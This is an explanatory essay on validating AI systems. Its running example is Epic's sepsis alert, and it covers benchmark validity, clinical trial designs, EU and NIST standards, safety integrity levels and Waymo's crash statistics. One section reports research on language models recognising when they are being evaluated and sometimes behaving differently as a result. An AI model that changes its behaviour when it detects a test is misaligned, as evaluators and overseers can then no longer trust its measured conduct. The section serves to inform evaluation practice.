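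The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour of a visit, when Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores if no blood count has come back yet. If those patients count as missed, the alert caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases.

In these figures, a patient counts as caught if any score before onset passed the threshold, however early. At Oregon, a quarter of the correct flags came more than 81 hours before onset, when a nurse who went to check would probably have found nothing wrong. If only sepsis within the next 12 hours is counted, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

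Even the improved definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a case. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, and so help create the case it predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly since the switch. That is somewhat reassuring, but all four systems had used the old alert before, so the comparison can't show what the rate would have been with no alert. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients died.

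### Models with no single intended use

Unlike the Epic model, which has one intended use, a language model can have many. One hospital might use it to summarise nurses' notes, another to draft letters to insurers, and a bank to answer complaints. The developer can test the model's general abilities and some common uses, but cannot validate it for purposes, users and settings that customers have yet to choose.

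The deployer can validate an AI system for its intended use with data and staff that the developer does not have. For example, a hospital that wants a language model to summarise nurses' notes for a sepsis alert can take 300 of its own notes, ask two experienced nurses to mark every mention of a possible infection, and count how many of these mentions appear in the summaries. It can also run each note five times to see whether the summary changes, include notes full of local abbreviations, and observe whether staff ever open the original note when a summary looks odd.

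The EU AI Act also uses terms, such as "appropriate accuracy", that need interpreting for each use case, as *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper's framework separates tests of a model from tests of the final product with its users. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft takes a similar approach. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) advises buyers to ask what a vendor's evaluation was meant to find out and what it did not test. These seem like the right questions, although a hospital may struggle to get the answers.

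### What a benchmark score measures

Developers of language models mostly offer benchmark scores as evidence. How well a score supports a claim depends on the benchmark's construct validity, meaning how well it measures what it is taken to measure. A set of medical exam questions might be labelled "clinical reasoning" but mostly test textbook recall. Epic had the same kind of problem with billing codes. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

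Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suggests retesting a model with the answer options reordered or with multiple-choice questions turned into fill-in-the-blank ones. A model that understands the subject should do about as well as before. The company also warns of contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. It cites analyses in which about 3% of benchmark questions could be found in public sources and, without this leakage, performance fell by 15%. The fall presumably applies to the leaked questions, since 3% of a test can't account for more than three percentage points of its score.

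NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, asks evaluators to state what they want to measure and how they will use the results, and to document whether each benchmark measures that directly or is only a proxy (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). According to the guidance, benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. They work less well when people take part in the task, so they are poorly suited to most of what the hospital wants to know about its nurses. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

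EPIC (2026), a privacy group unrelated to the software company, and 17 other organisations objected to the draft and asked for benchmarks specific to areas such as housing and lending. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy is not enough. The researchers ran 14 models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and repeated each task five times. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail at the same tasks, which a hospital could then give to a person. Or it might fail at different tasks on each run, so that nobody knows which results to check. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability barely improved. Newer models may be more reliable, but a buyer can't infer that from their accuracy.

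Hugging Face raises a broader objection to NIST's 2025 outline. It argues that testing, evaluation, verification and validation are only one approach among several, and that a standard should also allow for benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. This objection is partly about terminology, since "evaluation" as NIST uses it already covers interviews and benchmarks. It is stronger for exploratory testing, because a tester who tries things out to see what goes wrong does not yet have the set criteria that NIST's definition requires. For example, a nurse might discover that the summaries drop anything written in capitals, a fault that no specification or statement of intended use would have led an evaluator to look for. The hospital can then add a test for it.

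NIST is also working on evaluations that involve people. Its ARIA programme combines expert judgements with feedback from human testers (GovCIO Media, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). On 24 November 2026 the agency released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on measuring uplift, which usually means how much more people can do with a model than without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February.

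### When a model recognises a test

A sepsis alert can behave differently on archived data than on current patients' data, even though it cannot distinguish the two. This can happen because an archive may list a blood result at the time the nurse took the sample, although the ward did not receive it until an hour later. Language models pose a further problem because they can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

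Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline (cited in *Xeno-Interpretability*, 2026). Larger models are better at making this distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that in each one, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well.

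A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests under the two conditions. Other researchers found in 2026 that a reasoning model's behaviour changes little when it states that it is being tested. The danger so far looks real but varies between models, so an evaluator can't assume that a model is free of it just because most are.

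An evaluator cannot correct for a model's ability to recognise tests by lowering every score. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because a simulation has no real consequences. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator has refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A hospital that only wants summaries is better placed, because it can test the model on the day's real notes with the usual instructions, which leaves almost nothing for the model to recognise as a test.

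### Four ways to study the alert

Different studies check different assumptions, and the cheap ones leave the most open.

| Study | What the hospital does | Assumption it mainly checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Runs the alert on its own stored records | Its patients resemble those in the provider's test | Live data, the staff's response and the effect on patients |
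| Silent trial | Runs the alert on live data and hides the results from staff | The alert behaves on the ward as it did in the test | The staff's response and the effect on patients |
| Staged release | Switches the alert on in one ward, then in others | Staff use the alerts as the provider expects | Whether the alert caused any improvement |
| Randomised trial | Switches the alert on in wards chosen by lot and compares them with the rest | The score measures something that matters to patients | Other hospitals and later changes |

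*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. For six months in 2024, the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and later compared them with the actual lengths of stay. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service, in which the team also used the results to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents.

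In a silent trial nobody sees the alerts, so they cannot help to create the cases they predict. The hospital should therefore run one before it switches the alerts on. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to test both Epic models silently side by side, but by then the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. There is no agreed way to run such a trial, however. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that the terms and the reporting vary widely and that there is no formal guidance. A buyer who hears that an alert "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask how long the trial ran and what would have counted as failing.

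A staged release lets nurses use the alert in practice while limiting the harm if something goes wrong. The hospital can see how many alerts the nurses dismiss and whether they call a doctor sooner. If patients on a ward using the alert do better than last year's patients, the hospital can't easily tell why, since the ward may also have hired more staff or the winter may have been mild.

A randomised trial can separate the alert's effect from other causes. It should assign whole wards rather than individual patients, because a nurse who gets alerts about half the patients on a ward may start to watch the other half more closely. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should work backwards from patient outcomes, but accepts that randomised trials are expensive and treats silent trials as a useful step before them. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of a sepsis warning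 in an emergency department and measured how quickly patients got antibiotics.

Speed of treatment is a sensible measure and needs far fewer patients than a count of deaths, but it is again a proxy. Faster antibiotics help patients who have sepsis but not those the alert flagged by mistake. Even a trial's result goes out of date if the provider retrains the model a month later.

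## Standards and how they gain legal force

If the sepsis alert catches 60% of cases in a silent trial, somebody has to decide whether 60% is acceptable, and whether the hospital counted cases in a way that other hospitals would recognise. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out definitions, rules or guidance for many people to use repeatedly. Some standards specify acceptable results or how to count cases, but many cover other subjects.

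### Four kinds of standard

| Kind | What it fixes | Example for the sepsis alert | What a buyer learns if the alert conforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | The meaning of words | When a patient counts as having sepsis, and when it began | The provider and the hospital are talking about the same thing |
| Process or management | How an organisation works | The provider names a person who must approve each new version | The company works in an orderly way |
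| Measurement method | How to obtain a figure | A case counts as caught only if the alert sounded in the 12 hours before onset | The buyer can compare figures for different products |
| Performance threshold | The figure a product must reach | The alert must catch at least 80% of cases | The alert reaches a minimum level |

How useful a threshold is depends on the definition and measurement method behind it. Epic, for example, first counted sepsis cases by whether the hospital had billed them as sepsis. Catching 80% of those cases is easier than catching 80% of the cases that meet a clinical definition.

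How a standard defines validation can also change whether a system passes. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a draft from two European standards bodies, defines validation as verification against requirements that are adequate for the intended purpose. An alert that refreshes more slowly than specified but still suits the doctors who use it can therefore pass validation under ISO 9000 but not under the draft.

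A company can satisfy a process standard and still sell a bad product. Suppose the provider of the sepsis alert uses billing codes as its prediction target, as Epic first did. The provider records this choice, has a manager approve it, employs qualified staff, tests each version against its own pass mark of 80% and files the results. An auditor finds every document in order. The alert still has the same faults on the ward as Epic's first model, because billing codes are a poor target and nothing in the process standard rules them out.

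Process standards are still useful because a provider that keeps records and follows up complaints is more likely to discover such a mistake. Without such a process, a company might produce a good alert by luck and ruin it with the next update.

### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

A standard has no legal force of its own. In the EU it can gain some through an approach that dates from 1985, when lawmakers began to limit product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards. The AI Act follows this approach. For example, it requires high-risk systems (those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights) to have risk management, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, but it gives no figures. The sepsis alert would very probably count as high-risk, because it is medical software that needs an outside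 assessment before sale.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by sending a request to the standards bodies. It says its request for the AI Act covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers to explain the law and catch problems early, but they don't write the text or vote. Each draft then goes out for comment in a public enquiry, and normally to a formal vote.

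The European Commission reviews the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This citation creates a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat a system that meets the standard as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, as the Commission noted in its 2025 request, so meeting a standard on logging would create no presumption about accuracy. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act.

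Even then, the standard remains voluntary. The provider of the sepsis alert may comply another way, but it must justify its approach and supply evidence for each requirement. For a small company, this may cost more than following the standard.

### EN 18286, the first to complete the route

The first standard to complete all these steps was EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems, meaning the policies, procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard mainly to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the two bodies approved the standard in June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it gained legal effect on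 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

The Commission asked for a new standard because it found that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, did not match those of the Act.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 sets out requirements for providers, although the final wording may differ. A provider must identify the legal requirements that apply to its systems and write a strategy for meeting them. Senior managers must set a quality policy, supply the necessary resources and decide who is responsible for each legal requirement. They must also assign one specific role to oversee risk management and approve risk control measures. The provider must determine what skills its staff need, check that they have them, and keep its documents ready for auditors and authorities. Other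 clauses cover design, verification and validation, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A provider may outsource some of this work but remains responsible for it.

CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 uses "quality" to mean only compliance with the law, whereas in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, it includes what customers expect. The provider sets its own quality objectives, which must be verifiable and take the legal requirements into account. The draft contains no figure for missed cases or false alarms, so the provider of the sepsis alert could set a target of 80% or 60%. A regulator who thought 60% too low would have to rely on the Act's accuracy requirement.

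EN 18286 requires the provider to plan how its system will meet the Act's requirements on data, human oversight, accuracy and so on, but does not specify how well the system must perform on any of them. CEN and CENELEC are still writing the standards for those areas. EN 18286 is not specific to medicine or any other sector, and it applies to the provider, not to the hospital that chooses the alert's threshold and trains the nurses.

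EN 18286 also gives no presumption of conformity to developers of general-purpose models, such as the language model that might summarise the nurses' notes. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity either. EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas, so CEN-CENELEC's announcement that "This standard changes everything" seems premature.

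### Missed deadlines and new dates

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The dates up to August 2025 in this table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, more than a year before the AI Act enters into force |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
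| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and allows until August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to speed up the work |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force and postpones the rules for high-risk systems |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
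| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* reports that in October 2025 the two bodies asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote on any standard whose public enquiry was positive, and to deal with any comments in the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. In late October 2026, all except EN 18286 were still in development.

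Lawmakers postponed the legal deadlines instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. The Parliament's briefing gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, but the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is dated 8 July. A footnote in that text dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June, so the briefing may have the wrong month.

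The rules for listed uses now start 16 months later than planned, and those for regulated products 12 months later. The sepsis alert, as a medical device, would probably fall under the later date, 2 August 2028. If the provider puts it on the market before then, the rules will not apply to it unless the provider significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The dates don't depend on the standards, so the rules will apply from those dates even if JTC 21 is late again, unless lawmakers postpone them a second time.

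Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the criticism of the changes also seems fair for the standards. The regulation gives the committees more time but also more work, because the Commission must now request further standards to help manufacturers comply jointly with the AI Act and the law for their type of product.

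### The voluntary route in the United States

In the United States, the public agency NIST writes first drafts of AI standards, which it calls "zero drafts", and private bodies finish them. NIST chooses a topic after asking for suggestions, publishes a concept paper, writes a draft and revises it in response to comments. It then submits the draft as a proposal to a private standards body, which may reject or change it.

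NIST is piloting this with two topics. The first is the documentation of models and datasets, and NIST took comments on a full draft until 16 September 2026. The second is testing, evaluation, verification and validation, for which a standard is planned. NIST also considered standards on labelling AI-generated content and on describing the layers of technology behind an AI application, and may return to them if the pilot continues.

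The resulting standards are voluntary, and the American process has no equivalent to citation in the Official Journal. A hospital could still make one binding by writing it into its contract with the provider of a sepsis alert. Because no law depends on the standards, a late one doesn't postpone anyone's legal duties, as it can in Europe. But a provider that ignores a finished standard may face no consequences, and no public authority has to approve the final text.

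### Criticism of the standards committees

A standard that required sepsis alerts to catch 80% of cases would allow them to miss the other 20% in return for fewer false alarms. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a value judgment, and critics object that nobody elected the members of standards committees to make it.

The usual reply is that elected lawmakers set the essential requirements and public authorities check the resulting standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and confirm that a standard complies before citing it. The Commission accepts this duty. It also points out that the Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, after which the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

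These checks work much better when the law is precise. If the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy, an objector will struggle to show that a threshold of 60% is too low. The Commission also says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content once the legal aims are met, and a threshold is both technical content and a value judgement. EN 18286 avoids this problem by setting no thresholds, but that leaves the judgement to the company selling the product, which is little better for patients.

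Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the standards committees' minutes and the affiliations of their experts. The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing who the experts work for.

CEN-CENELEC respond that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small firms, academics and charities. They also say that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The EU also funds some experts. Its StandICT.eu programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts in digital standards, or roughly €8,000 each. That might cover travel and some of an expert's time, but not a permanent place on a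 committee.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing who employs the experts. Even a balanced membership list would not settle the matter, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and a charity usually can't. The small drafting group of October 2025 may have widened this gap, because only experts who were already active could join. The complaint has had some effect. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to act on the issue.

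Standards bodies also sell their texts. A patient who wants to know what the law expected of the alert's provider can read the AI Act for free, but normally has to buy EN 18286. In March 2024, the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, in a case that Public.Resource.Org and another group brought against the Commission. The European Commission (2024) has since acknowledged that people may request them under the EU's rules on access to documents. This largely answers the objection in principle, but a patient still has to know that the standard exists, file a request and wait.

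A harder objection to answer is that standards go out of date faster than committees can write them. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from request to citation, and models changed a great deal in that time. The best defence is that a process standard goes out of date slowly because it doesn't depend on a particular technique. The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to keep up with the state of the art, and a provider can always use a newer method if it can justify it. But a standard that applies equally well to any technique gives a hospital little information about whether a particular alert works. A standard that set a threshold, or specified a method for testing language models, would be more informative but would need revising far more often.

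NIST reports that people want AI standards sooner and with a wider range of contributors, and considers doing both especially difficult. Under Europe's faster procedure, a standard could gain legal force with objections to it left until the next version.

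## Safety standards and the evidence that can meet them

Unlike EN 18286, some older safety standards for machinery and aircraft set numerical limits on failure. Some of these limits are so strict that no feasible test could show that a product meets them.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers, defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. IEC (2022) shortens the definition to "freedom from unacceptable risk". Under either wording, a sepsis alert can be safe and still miss patients, if somebody has decided how many missed patients are acceptable. The ISO/IEC guide advises against using the word "safe" where it adds no information, because readers may take it as a guarantee that nothing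 can go wrong.

Safety differs from accuracy, which counts all errors equally. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, an alert that never sounds is right for about 97% of patients but helps no one. Safety also differs from reliability, which means working as required every time. An alert that never sounds for patients with no recent blood result is dangerous for them, but it may be perfectly reliable if it was specified to work that way. An alert that often shuts down is unreliable, but it is fairly safe if it notifies the nurses each time.

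Security, or protection against deliberate attack, needs different evidence because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Ordinary patients might trigger a fault once in a billion readings, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

### Hazard analysis and safety integrity levels

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the hazards, work out how each could injure someone, and estimate how often that would happen and how bad it would be. ISO and IEC tell them to start with the likely users and the intended use, add any misuse they could readily predict, and consider each stage of the product's life from installation to disposal. If a risk is not tolerable, they reduce it and assess it again.

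One hazard of the sepsis alert is that the feed from the hospital's records stops, the alert falls silent and the nurses assume that no patient is developing sepsis. Suppose the feed fails unnoticed on one day in 100, and one patient a day develops sepsis. When the feed is down, staff who rely on the alert overlook one sepsis patient in 20, and one in five of the patients they overlook dies as a result. Multiplying these figures gives one death in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If the hospital will tolerate one such death in 1,000 years, it has to cut the risk by a factor of about 37.

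ISO/IEC's order of priority is to design the hazard out, then add guards, and use warnings to users only for the risk that remains. Here the provider might add a watchdog, a separate program that pages the ward when no readings have arrived for half an hour. The watchdog must fail no more than one in every 37 times the ward needs it.

The watchdog is a safety function. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC gives the risk reduction for each level, and a chart from the instrument maker PR electronics adds failure rates for functions that work constantly, such as a car's brakes.

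| Level | Factor by which the function reduces the risk | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

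The watchdog's factor of 37 puts it in SIL 1. The level applies to the safety function, not the whole product, so a seller who calls an AI model "SIL 2" has not said what the model is supposed to prevent.

Many dangerous failures come from mistakes in specifying or changing a system, not from worn-out parts. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The main cause was a bad specification in 44% of them, and a change made after the system entered service in another 20%.

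People disagree about whether the numbers in the table can apply to such failures. According to itemis, a software company, they apply only to random hardware failures, and nobody can sensibly put a probability on a fault in software. IEC 61508 therefore also demands stricter development methods at each higher level. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue against exempting software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, because if the rest of a risk calculation is in numbers, the software needs a number too.

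In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli explain how software can have a failure rate. A program is either right or wrong for a given input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. It seems better to treat software failures as random in this way, particularly for a learning system, since its designers already expect it to be wrong a certain proportion of the time.

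### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out any value of p that would have given such a clean run a chance of less than 5%. The largest value left satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

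p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. (For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.)

The watchdog needs to catch about 110 simulated outages without a miss, a test an engineer could probably run in an afternoon. A SIL 1 function in constant use is harder to test. Showing that it fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is 34 years on one machine or about four months on a hundred.

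For airliners, Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Showing this by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

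The rule holds only if the trials resemble real use, the system stays the same throughout and somebody notices every failure. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program, and the fix may have introduced another fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the new version for a long time.

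*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If one person died along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles if the rate were close to that of human drivers.

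### Waymo's crash record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The project is now the taxi company Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts in this table are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes, except that the expected number of deaths comes from Kalra and Paddock's national rate.

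| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Deaths | 3 | No separate count | Not yet measurable |

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of expected events, and only indirectly on the miles driven. A count of random events typically varies by about its own square root. Human drivers would therefore have had 1,020 injury crashes, give or take about 32, so chance cannot explain a count of 180. Only three deaths would be expected over the same distance, and human drivers would have none about 5% of the time. Even a record with no deaths would barely count as evidence, and a single death would make it too weak to use. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

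Evidence about common harms accumulates much faster than evidence about rare ones. Injuries on American roads are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a self-driving fleet that never injured anyone would need about 4 million miles to show that its injury rate is lower than that of human drivers.

Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since speeding, drunk driving and distraction cause many of both. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided all of them, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. But a driverless car may have rare faults that human drivers don't. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, describe how a car from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. An injury rate can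 stay low for years before such a fault affects it.

Teoh and colleagues, some of whom work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), checked Waymo's claims independently. Human drivers don't report many small collisions to the police, but driverless car companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The overall crash rate ranged from 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

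The agreement between the two analyses is reassuring, although both depend on Waymo's own mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that only operators that publish their mileage can be studied this way, so the results are not evidence about other companies' cars.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of its cities has much snow. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so the result doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person. The company pools the miles driven by every version of its software, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The current version has driven only a fraction of the 271 million miles, so applying the pooled result to it means assuming that it is at least as good as the earlier ones.

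### Why testing runs out

Butler and Finelli argue that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, as do Littlewood and Strigini. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and engineers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years for the first failure.

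Littlewood and Strigini get a similar result by calculating what a tester should believe after seeing t hours without a failure. If the tester started with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another s hours without a failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million.

Developers fix faults as they find them, and can try to predict the final failure rate from the trend. Butler and Finelli did this with a program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would take 23 fixes to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault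 takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Neither paper claims that such systems are unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. Engineers knew this from long use of many switches, but a new aircraft has no such record when someone has to approve it.

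The argument also does not apply to modest targets. The provider of the sepsis alert can establish an 80% detection rate with 2,000 cases. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case. Measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, even though another part of the standard accepts that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

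### Ways around the arithmetic

Engineers usually reply that nobody has to rely on testing alone, and that redundancy is one option. Suppose three programs vote on each decision, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two will fail together in about three runs in a trillion. At one run a second, that is roughly one failure in 90 million hours, even though testers only need to measure failure rates of one in a million.

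The safety estimate for a system that runs several versions of a program depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in any given hour could be as high as 1 in 100. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Two neural networks trained on the same patient records would probably fail on the same inputs even more often than programs written by two different people.

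Testing can't justify the assumption of independent failures either. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A tester could run them for 100 years without seeing a joint failure and conclude that the system is about 300 times as reliable as it is. Redundancy is more convincing when the backup is of a different kind, such as a nurse who checks every patient twice a shift whether or not the alert has sounded.

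Testers also know how the developers built the system and how their earlier products performed, but this helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed again. That leaves about an 8% chance that the next product will miss its target, which is far greater than one in a billion. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

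Expert opinion has the same problem. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is confident in a claim but not certain of it. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a program fails at most once in 1,000 uses. In the worst case, the program fails every time if the claim is wrong, so the overall chance of failure is about 1.1%. The expert's doubt contributes about ten times as much to that figure as the claimed failure rate does. Formal proof can reduce such doubt, but only for properties that someone can write down.

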